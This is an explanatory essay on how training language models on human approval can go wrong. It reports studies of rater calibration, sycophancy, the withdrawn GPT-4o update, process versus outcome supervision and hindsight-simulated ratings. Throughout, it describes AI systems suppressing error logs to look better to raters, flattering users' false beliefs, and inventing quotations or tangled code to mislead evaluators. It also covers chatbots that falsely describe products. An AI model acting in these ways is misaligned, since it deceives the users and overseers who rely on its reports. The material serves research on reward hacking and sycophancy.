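The rater may eventually notice and lower her rating of confident answers to 0.6. Her average rating is then correct again, but she now gives every answer the same rating, so training can't use her ratings to favor one answer over another. The policy's tone also no longer indicates which answers are right.

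Calibration wouldn't have prevented this even if she had never fallen behind. While the earlier policy was still in use, she gave 0.9 to every confident answer, including the one in ten that were wrong, and 0.3 to every hesitant answer, including the three in ten that were right. Her ratings were accurate on average, but training depends on the differences between ratings, so it favoured confidence from the first update. The same ratings also reward a policy for learning more answers well enough to state them confidently, but a change of tone is usually easier to learn than a fact.

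A reward model is especially likely to become outdated, because it usually learns from comparisons that people made before the policy began to change. This is another reason to penalize the policy for drifting from the starting model, since the penalty keeps its outputs close to the kind on which the reward model's predictions were tested.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

The rater in the table saw each answer in full. Someone who rates an agent often sees much less, such as a final report or a log. Lang and colleagues model a rater who sees only some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever attempt has the higher expected value under that belief. But the training procedure treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so it learns to score attempts by how good they look to her.

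In their main example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics cards. Installing the driver adds 1 to the reward. Installing CUDA adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also run the installation with a setting that discards error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts 1 more. The rater sees only the log. When it contains nothing about CUDA, she thinks the agent is as likely to have hidden a failure as to have never tried the installation.

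She therefore values a silent log at −2, halfway between 1 for stopping after the driver and −5 for a hidden failure. A failure that appears in the log is worth −4, so hiding it makes the result look two points better to her, though it is actually one point worse. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the average values are as follows.

| What the agent does | True value | Value as the rater sees it |
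|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on her approval selects the third option. With these values, it does so unless she thinks a silent log has more than a 5/6 chance of concealing a failure. Lang and colleagues trained a reward model on a simulated rater's choices, and the agent's behaviour switched at exactly the threshold they had calculated. A rater calibrated for an agent that always hides its errors would know that every silent log meant a failure, so she would value the third option at 3, its true value, and training would select honest logging.

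Making raters suspicious of all silent logs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose CUDA works only 10% of the time, so the best choice is to stop after the driver, for a value of 1. A rater who is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure will value that choice at −4.4. The agent then learns to attempt the installation and log the likely failure, even though this is worth −2.5 on average, because the rater would value a silent log even less.

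Lang and colleagues call the first failure *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. They prove that whenever training on partial observations selects a policy that isn't truly the best, at least one of the two must occur. Let $J$ be a policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value as the rater sees it. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which she overrates its results, and $E^-$ the average amount by which she underrates them. Then for every policy

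$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

If a policy looks at least as good as the best one but is actually worse, its left-hand side is larger than the best policy's. The rater must therefore overrate it more (a larger $E^+$) or underrate it less (a smaller $E^-$). "Deceptive" doesn't imply intent here, since the proof assumes only that the same events always look the same to the rater.

One possible remedy is to give the training procedure information about what the rater can see and tends to believe. This led to the best policy in three of four simulated cases. It failed in the fourth because the rater's choices were consistent with several different sets of values. For instance, when CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so her choices can't show how she values each behavior. Real raters' beliefs are also much harder to specify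 than a simulated rater's.

### Agreeing with the user

Raters may also take agreement with their own views as a sign that an answer is right. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes or wants to hear, even when it is false or unwise. A belief-relative reward can teach it without anyone being careless. Someone who believes that antibiotics cure flu will honestly rate an answer that says so as correct. (When people want comfort, pleasing them may be part of doing the task well, but that doesn't apply to facts about flu.)

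Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested in 2023. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

They then looked for the cause in human ratings. GPT-4 labelled 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, in 15,000 pairs of answers from a widely used set of human comparisons. A statistical model then used these labels to predict which answer people had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors, but raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

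The reward model behind Claude 2 had clearer faults. It scored a convincing false answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the correction usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer scored higher 45% of the time. In another test, the researchers told a model to agree with users, sampled 4,096 answers to each of these misconceptions, and used the reward model to select the best one. About 75% of the selected answers were sycophantic, compared with about 25% when the answers were selected by a judge that always ranked truthful answers higher.

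The effect of such a reward model on a policy in training was less clear. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but when the researchers used the reward model to select among an earlier model's answers, some forms decreased. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so approval can't have been its only source.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

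The best-known case of sycophancy involved ratings by users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

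Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If a policy learns to please users without helping them more, it will also please the users in a trial. The testers, by contrast, judged the model against a written description of how it should behave, so they had a standard other than their own enjoyment. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of several changes made at once, and it doesn't establish how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed.

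### How much preference data contribute

A small preference for agreement can have a large effect on a policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Suppose that the starting model agrees with a user's false belief with probability $p$. Let $\Delta$ be the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting the user, and let $\beta$ measure how hard training pushes towards high rewards. When $\beta$ is small, the change in the rate of agreement is approximately

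$$\beta\, p(1-p)\, \Delta$$

Training on raters' approval increases sycophancy if agreeing with false beliefs earns more approval on average than disagreeing with them. The increase is largest when the starting model is about equally likely to agree or disagree, and very small when it almost never agrees.

Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time. The formula that reward models use converts this to a reward gap of about 0.41. If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections earn another, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of $1.5^\beta$. A model that agreed with 30% of false beliefs would then agree with 39% at $\beta = 1$ and 76% at $\beta = 5$. One that started at 1% would reach only 7% at $\beta = 5$.

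The averages can mislead under strong optimization, because a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can outweigh an overall preference for corrections. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that such reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every set-up they tried. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing agreement.

Whether real raters have such a preference depends on who they are and what they are rating. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human comparisons. Unlike many earlier studies, theirs also recorded whether the user's claim was valid, since agreeing with a true claim isn't sycophantic. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more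 agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| Who compared the answers | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd-workers imagining they had written the request (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Users of a public voting site (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

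Much of the preference for agreement is therefore reasonable, because it occurs where the user is right. A policy could still learn from it to agree whether or not the user is right. The voting site is the exception among the three datasets, because people there strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral claims. A belief-relative account would predict this, since those voters were often judging replies to their own claims. But the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

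Approval isn't the main source of sycophancy in every model. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. Three tests covered giving up correct answers under pressure, echoing opinions, and flattering people who ask for advice. After learning to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

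The largest later increase came after OLMo 3's preference training, in a stage that used verified rewards. The model's rate of echoing opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. This is one test of one model, but it does not support the idea that verified rewards reliably prevent sycophancy.

These findings don't fully rule out human approval as a cause of sycophancy. Some of the example answers may have come from people or models that had already learned what raters like. The three models also learned from fixed sets of comparisons, while the GPT-4o update used ratings from the people in the conversation. Most plausibly, imitation produces much of a model's sycophancy, and training on approval adds to it when the raters favour agreement and the training is strong enough.

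### Training a model to persuade its raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model on approval could make it better at misleading people, even when nobody had designed the reward for that purpose. They trained small models on two tasks and had people judge the outputs from before and after training.

In the first task, a model based on Llama 2 read a passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the second task, a model wrote programs for difficult problems, and the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests. This reward has the form of a verified reward, but the researchers chose it to imitate human raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

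The raters for the second task were ten students who knew Python. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and did not tell raters which model had produced each output.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
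| Passages, reward from verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward from general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed on either task, so the extra approval was almost entirely undeserved. The raters didn't put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on passages before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Rewarding correctness instead of approval raised accuracy, and the model's remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

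The trained models' mistakes were harder to detect. Before training, a model might defend one option and then end up arguing for the other. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and some contained invented quotations with impressive statistics. Its programs became more tangled, so raters relied more on running tests than on reading the code. Such changes remove the signs people had used to recognize bad answers. The policy in the calibration example did the same by always sounding confident.

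### The missing passages

The study became a standard example of training on approval going wrong by itself. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll had planned to build on it, but found problems in its code. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) that neither the policy nor the reward models had the necessary evidence in the passage task.

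The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before the policy saw it. The critics had GPT-4o check whether the remaining text was enough to answer each question, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward models saw only the question, the two options and the argument, with none of the passage. Under these conditions, the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could reward arguments only for sounding right. In the critics' own runs with the original code, the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

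Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general preferences as the reward. They gave the full passages to both the policy and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original training.

Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design. They argued that real raters often lack the time to check a long source, and that widely used training software often cuts long texts. Their paper, however, mentions neither restriction and presents the set-up as ordinary practice. A judge without the passage fairly represents some raters, but an experiment with such a judge can't show what a model learns from approval when raters can check its answers.

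The critics' evidence has gaps too. They retrained the models in only one of the three set-ups, and they did not repeat the human study. When they reintroduced the cuts to the passages but kept the new model and prompting, accuracy fell back to near chance, but it no longer declined as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the policy failed to improve, but the older model or its prompting must have contributed to the decline seen with the original code. For programs, they found that the original code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs, but they did not test how much it mattered.

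The human raters had the full passages, though only for three minutes, and they approved many more wrong answers after the policy was trained, so the re-examination does not explain away the human results. The policy had learned its arguments by persuading a judge that could not see the passage, but those arguments also persuaded raters who could read it in a hurry.

Chandna and colleagues agree that optimizing for human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead people, and that this has already happened in deployed products. But they attribute those cases to feedback from users rather than ratings from paid annotators, and doubt that the original experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

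### What better evidence can do

The repeated experiment also shows that training on approval can improve accuracy. Its reward model was trained on general human preferences rather than an answer key for these passages, yet training on its scores raised accuracy to 72%. With the same model and prompting but little or no passage, accuracy stayed near chance. Because the repeated experiment restored the passages to both the policy and the reward model, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from giving the reward model more information.

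Giving a rater more to read doesn't always give her better evidence. A longer argument from the policy adds to what she sees, but training can shape every word of it. The passage is more useful because the policy can't change it. A complete log is better than the agent's own summary for the same reason, as long as the agent has no way to suppress entries. Full information is expensive, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few ratings based on it with many cheaper ones based on partial information. (Raters can also wait and judge an answer by its results, which changes what their ratings measure.)

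A rater's own checks can lose their value if they are predictable. The students in the programming study could run whatever tests they liked, so they didn't have to rely on what the model had written. Wen and colleagues nevertheless describe incorrect programs from the trained model that passed all three to five tests a rater had written, although the model had never seen those tests. Before training, incorrect programs had typically failed the first test. The model had learned to pass the kind of simple tests that people wrote.

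## Judging before and after the result is known

A rater can also wait to judge an answer until someone has acted on it and the result is known. The result is evidence that doesn't depend on how persuasive the answer was, but it partly reflects luck.

### Good decisions with bad results

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students a series of similar cases. In one, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated each decision and "the quality of thinking that went into it" from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had taken the same risk for the same reasons.

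Baron and Hershey call this *outcome bias*. Across all matched cases, ratings were 0.70 points higher after a good result. Of the eight students they questioned afterwards, seven said results should not affect the ratings, but those seven showed the bias too.

The students may have suspected that the physician knew more than they did. A later experiment therefore used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where the person choosing could know nothing more about the odds than the people judging him. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even when he took the $200, the result of the gamble he had turned down affected the ratings, which were 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won.

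Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one result. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Only 44 participants said results shouldn't count, and they also rated the successful decision higher, at 1.71 against 0.96. Most of the others thought results should count, so the effect was not simply a mistake on their part.

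Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can properly infer some of it from the result. Trainers often can't see whether a policy had good grounds for a date or made it up, so a correct date is some evidence that it had grounds. The result is irrelevant to judging the quality of the choice only when the judge already knows all the evidence the policy had.

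### Whether results should count

Philosophers discuss this question under the name *moral luck*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) starts from the control principle, which says that we can morally assess people for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under their control. Suppose two drivers forget to have their brakes checked and the brakes fail on both cars, but only one driver has a child in the way. The control principle implies that the drivers deserve the same assessment. Yet most people put more blame on the driver who hits the child, and American law punishes murder more severely than attempted murder.

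Adam Smith thought that people ultimately deserve praise or blame only for their intentions. Thomas Nagel, who shaped the modern debate with Bernard Williams, replied that luck affects intentions too, because nobody controls the circumstances and upbringing that formed them. Zimmerman accepts that the driver who kills is responsible for more things than the other driver, but thinks both may be equally blameworthy.

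As Littlejohn explains, Zimmerman also holds that we have a right not to be put at risk by others, but no right not to be harmed by them. This seems to imply that someone who harms another person through an act that didn't look risky owes no compensation, which is harder to accept than the claim about blame.

A trainer can leave most of this dispute aside because it concerns what people deserve. A low score for an unlucky answer may be unfair without doing harm, as long as the scores over many cases lead to the right policy, and whether they do is a statistical question.

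### How luck affects training

Suppose one treatment cures 90% of patients and another cures 80%, and the reward is 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. The average rewards are then 0.9 and 0.8, so training on results favours the better treatment. Luck makes the comparison noisy but doesn't bias it. If one patient gets each treatment, the better treatment gets the higher reward 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.2) and the worse one does 8% of the time (0.1 × 0.8). The other 74% of comparisons are ties.

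The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of results needed for each treatment:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.2)}{(0.9 - 0.8)^2} \approx 196$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a nonexistent difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real one. So it takes about 200 results per treatment to tell them apart. If the cure rates were 90% and 85%, it would take nearly 700. The same noise determines how many cases a training procedure needs before its small updates reliably add up in the right direction, even though it doesn't run a significance test before each one.

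Now suppose a judge sees what the physician saw and rates each decision by its chance of success, before anyone knows the result. If she is calibrated for each treatment separately, her average ratings will also be 0.9 and 0.8. Let $R$ be the result and $q$ her rating. The variance of the results splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(R) = \text{Var}(q) + E[q(1-q)]$$

The first part comes from real differences between patients, and the second is luck, which doesn't affect her ratings. Suppose that, for each treatment, half the patients have a chance of a cure eight percentage points above the treatment's average and half have a chance eight points below it. The variance of her ratings is then 0.0064 for each treatment, while the variance of the results is 0.09 for one and 0.16 for the other. By the same formula, about ten ratings per treatment would be as informative as 196 results.

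This advantage depends on her calibration. If she overrates the worse treatment by 12 points, she will prefer it on average, and more ratings will only make that wrong preference look more certain. Checking her calibration also requires results. In this example, the trainer would need about 190 per treatment to detect a ten-point error in her comparison, because the difference between a result and her rating still includes all the luck in that result. The judge therefore saves effort only if she can rate many more decisions of the same kind after the check.

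A slightly biased judge can still be more accurate than a small number of results. With $n$ results per treatment, the estimated difference between treatments has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is ten percentage points for 25 results and two for 625. A judge whose comparison is off by two points will typically be more accurate than the results until the trainer has more than 600 per treatment.

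Luck averages out only across different cases. GRPO compares several answers to the same question, and the reward for each one depends on the same facts. If a patient reacts badly to a treatment that the evidence favoured, every answer recommending it scores badly. Sampling more answers about that patient doesn't correct for this, so the trainer needs data from more patients.

Outcome bias in human raters may do less harm in training than in a courtroom. Suppose a calibrated rater starts from the chance of success, $q$, and moves part of the way towards the actual result, $R$. Her rating is then $q + \lambda(R - q)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight she gives to the result. Because she is calibrated, $R - q$ averages zero, so the bias adds noise but leaves her average rating correct.

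If raters reacted more strongly to bad results than to good ones, training could favour a different treatment. Suppose a treatment is worth 60 in 95% of cases and −100 in the other 5%. Its average value is 52, slightly better than a safe treatment worth 50. Raters who count the loss double would value it at 47 on average, and training on their ratings would favour the safe treatment. Neither the original experiment nor the replication included people who didn't know the result, so these studies can't show whether raters lower their ratings after failures more than they raise them after successes.

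### Right answers from wrong steps

A policy can also reach the right answer by luck, through faulty reasoning, even when the question involves no chance. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The question is how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained only on final answers wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and correctly answered 12.

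Whether accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is an error depends on what the trainer wanted. Gupta and Joshi note that such an answer is a false positive if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning.

*Outcome supervision* gives feedback only on the final result, while *process supervision* gives feedback on each step. In mathematics, process supervision comes close to an evidence-relative standard that uses the policy's own evidence, because whether a step follows depends on the problem and the earlier steps, all of which the policy had. The rater can judge each step without guessing what the policy knew or waiting for the final answer.

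Uesato and colleagues compared the two approaches on school mathematics. They trained one version of a 70-billion-parameter model by reinforcement on final answers and another to imitate complete human solutions. The two versions gave wrong answers about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time. Among solutions with the right answer, however, human checkers found a faulty step in 19.8% of the first version's and 11.4% of the second's. These figures are rough, since the 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both checkers have to agree that a step is wrong and rises to 31.7% if one is enough.

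The researchers also reduced faulty reasoning without training on step labels. They trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions matched people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognizing a valid step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they used this reward model in place of the answer check during training, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5% of solutions with right answers.

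In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in solutions from a model based on GPT-4, and a reward model learned to predict the labels. It scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so 20 steps that were each 98% likely to be correct would score 0.67. The researchers used it to choose among 100 solutions to each of about 230 recent exam and competition questions. It chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for picking the most common answer.

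The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on identical ones, using their large reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels still did best. Whole-solution labels that took faulty reasoning into account did better than those based only on the final answer, so correct answers reached through faulty reasoning explain part of the difference. But the researchers only selected among finished solutions and never trained the model that wrote them, so the experiment doesn't show what a policy would learn from either kind of feedback.

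### What rewarding answers can teach about reasoning

Later work suggests that rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning considerably. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a mathematics answer as a success only if a judging model also accepts the reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, the base model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning. After training on answers alone, its reasoning was consistently sound, even when the judge had to accept it in each of several checks.

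As with the sum of primes, sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, so training favours it on average, even though training sometimes rewards unsound reasoning. The paper's theory covers only the training prompts, so it doesn't guarantee that the improvement carries over to all others. The judge may also have missed some persuasive errors.

This pressure disappears if flawed reasoning succeeds as often as sound reasoning. The remark about two days in a day didn't affect the arithmetic, so a reward for the answer doesn't discourage it.

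*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses information theory to work out when a reward for outcomes alone makes a model keep track of steps. The model reasons before predicting whether a solution is right, and only the prediction earns a reward. Let $D$ be whether the solution is right, $R$ what the model has to go on before it reasons, $Z$ its reasoning, and $Y$ the validity of each step. $H$ measures the uncertainty that remains. The information in the reasoning about which steps are valid is then at least

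$$H(D \mid R) - H(D \mid Z, R) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome before the model reasons, which is small if a shortcut reveals the outcome. The second is the uncertainty left after reasoning, which is small if the model predicts well. The third is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew which steps were valid, which is large when invalid steps often lead to right answers. The bound gives the strongest guarantee when there are no shortcuts, the model predicts well, and invalid steps usually lead to wrong answers. School mathematics often meets these conditions, which may be why Uesato and colleagues' reward model came to resemble a model that judges steps.

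Other tasks meet these conditions less well. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), models solving competition mathematics problems very rarely gave a right answer with invalid reasoning, but when they had to pick which of two responses people preferred, they often chose correctly and gave a flawed critique. Guessing would be right half the time on such a task, so a correct choice is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound.

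Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from a solution's total score does not require fundamentally more data than learning from a score for every step, provided that the training data cover the relevant steps well enough. Their method fits a reward to each step so that the rewards in every solution add up to its total score, then trains on these fitted rewards. The error bound grows with the number of steps $H$ as $H^{3/2}$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of solutions. Doubling the length of solutions therefore requires at most eight times as many of them for the same guarantee, other things equal.

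The proof assumes that the total is the sum of the steps' true rewards. If those rewards are meant to reflect valid reasoning, an answer key breaks this assumption, because it gives the mask solution full marks even though one of its steps should have lost marks. A single total can be as useful for training as an itemized score only if it includes the deductions for bad steps.

Jia and colleagues also prove that a step's advantage, meaning how much the step changes the expected final score, can serve as an ideal reward for it. Trainers can estimate advantages without human labels by completing a solution many times from the same point. These rewards help a policy learn which steps lead to right answers, but they don't penalize nonsense that leaves the answer unchanged.

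### Faults in step rewards

Rewarding steps brings back some of the problems of approval. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that step scores can favour fluent solutions that end in wrong answers. It re-centres the scores of wrong solutions so that they gain nothing as a group, and a wrong solution can score well only relative to other wrong ones. This raised accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks, and further tests showed that the gains did not come simply from adding step rewards. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that without some constraint on the whole solution, step feedback can also lead to overlong or unnecessary reasoning.

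A grader may also approve a flawed argument because the writer has adapted it to the grader's objections. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), one copy of a model wrote proofs and another graded them. After the writer revised a deeply flawed proof in response to feedback, the grader accepted it almost completely. The paper suggests that the revisions removed the faults the grader could detect. The writer had not trained against this grader, so feedback within a single attempt was enough to mislead the grader.

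*PRIME* (2026), a benchmark in mathematics and engineering, tests whether verifiers can catch such faults. Some of its solutions reach the correct final result through a flawed derivation, and a verifier that checks only the result will accept them.

Even accurate checking of steps covers only what the policy wrote. Uesato and colleagues caution that the written steps may not represent the computation that produced the answer. Wang and colleagues list fabricated reasoning as one danger of rewarding answers alone, but rewarding convincing steps could also encourage it.

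Judging actions before their results are known has an advantage outside mathematics. If an assistant talks to the same person for months and training rewards her overall satisfaction, the assistant may learn to change her preferences so that she becomes easier to please. Uesato and colleagues argue that rating each action on its own merits removes this incentive, because later changes in her preferences don't affect the ratings of the actions that caused them.

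### Rating advice after its results

Waiting to rate an answer can be worthwhile when its value depends on what someone does with it. A customer who rates shopping advice immediately is predicting how happy she will be with her purchase, and much of her evidence comes from the adviser. Suppose she needs a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot falsely claims that two of the three in stock have it. She expects to be pleased with either of those two, so she rates the conversation highly.

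Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose *hindsight simulation* as a remedy. After the conversation, a real or simulated customer decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the result of that decision, and the rater sees the result before giving a rating. Let $a$ be the customer's decision, $s$ the facts about the products and $U$ her utility. In simplified form, the two ratings estimate

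$$V_{\text{before}} = E_{s \sim b}[U(s, a)], \qquad V_{\text{after}} = E_{s \sim w}[U(s, a)]$$

Here $b$ is what the customer believes after talking to the adviser, and $w$ is what the simulator predicts. The adviser can raise the first value by changing her decision or her beliefs. If the trainer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, the adviser can raise the second only by changing her decision. A false claim that a television has 8K resolution may persuade her to buy it, but it won't change the television's resolution in the simulation.

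In the main experiments, the chatbot saw a table listing the prices and eight features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, played the customer, simulated the results and gave the ratings. Each chatbot learned from 10,000 comparisons.

The researchers measured *true utility* by a fixed rule. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when the cheapest suitable product was $1,000 scored 0.67. The table gives results for a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B.

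| Ratings used in training | Average rating (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a result simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a result simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings produced a chatbot that pleased nearly every simulated customer but led most of them to buy something unsuitable. Showing simulated results before the rating prevented this, even when the results came from the weaker model, which predicted them less accurately. Keeping the results independent of the conversation may therefore have mattered more than making them very accurate.

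Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants asked about the price and the feature they needed, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product. A return counted as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
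|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, so a company that surveyed customers at the end of a conversation would have found no reason to prefer the better one. Immediate ratings did correlate with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but not significantly for the other, so customers' first impressions become useful evidence again once a chatbot describes its products honestly.

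The benefit extended somewhat beyond shopping, the only subject either chatbot had trained on. On the hallucination tasks of TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark, the untrained model averaged 0.44. Training on immediate ratings lowered the average to 0.43, while training on hindsight ratings raised it to 0.50.

### Limits of simulated results

A model produced all the ratings used in training, and the people in this study tested the finished chatbots. Liang and colleagues separately studied how well the model's ratings matched human ones, but they did not train a chatbot on hindsight ratings from people. Real customers may be less consistent than the model, or may blame the chatbot for a disappointing product that it had described accurately.

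Luck also had little effect on the results of these tasks. The chatbot had the product table, so unless a feature was unspecified, a customer who bought the wrong television had probably received bad advice. Baron and Hershey would accept a result as evidence about the adviser in such a case. In medicine or finance, good advice often has bad results, so a single result would be as noisy a sign of the advice's quality as in the example of the two treatments.

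A simulator could reduce that noise by running the same decision hundreds of times and showing the rater the average result. But the average would depend entirely on the simulator's probabilities, so rating the decision this way would in effect be judging it before the result is known, with the same low variance and the same need for calibration.

The policy can learn which decisions the simulator overrates and steer customers towards them, even though it can't persuade the simulator to give a better result. Such an error would work like a systematic false positive in a verifier. The risk is probably greater when the policy's own model simulates the results, since the policy and the simulator may then make the same mistakes about the products.

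Another gap is that customers who buy nothing learn nothing new in hindsight. If the chatbot wrongly tells someone that no television meets her needs, she leaves without one and may never discover the mistake. Showing her the full product table would solve this in a shop, but people who turn down a job or an operation usually can't find out what would have happened if they had accepted.

Some consequences also take a long time to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that if later results count for less by a factor $\gamma$ per step, then $N$ steps of hindsight leave an error of at most

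$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r} - \underline{r})}{1 - \gamma}$$

in the comparison between two policies, where $\bar{r}$ and $\underline{r}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards in a step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 10. Ten steps of hindsight leave a possible error of 3.1, and 50 steps leave less than 0.05. A customer can check a television's resolution on the first day, but advice about a career might need decades of simulated life, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

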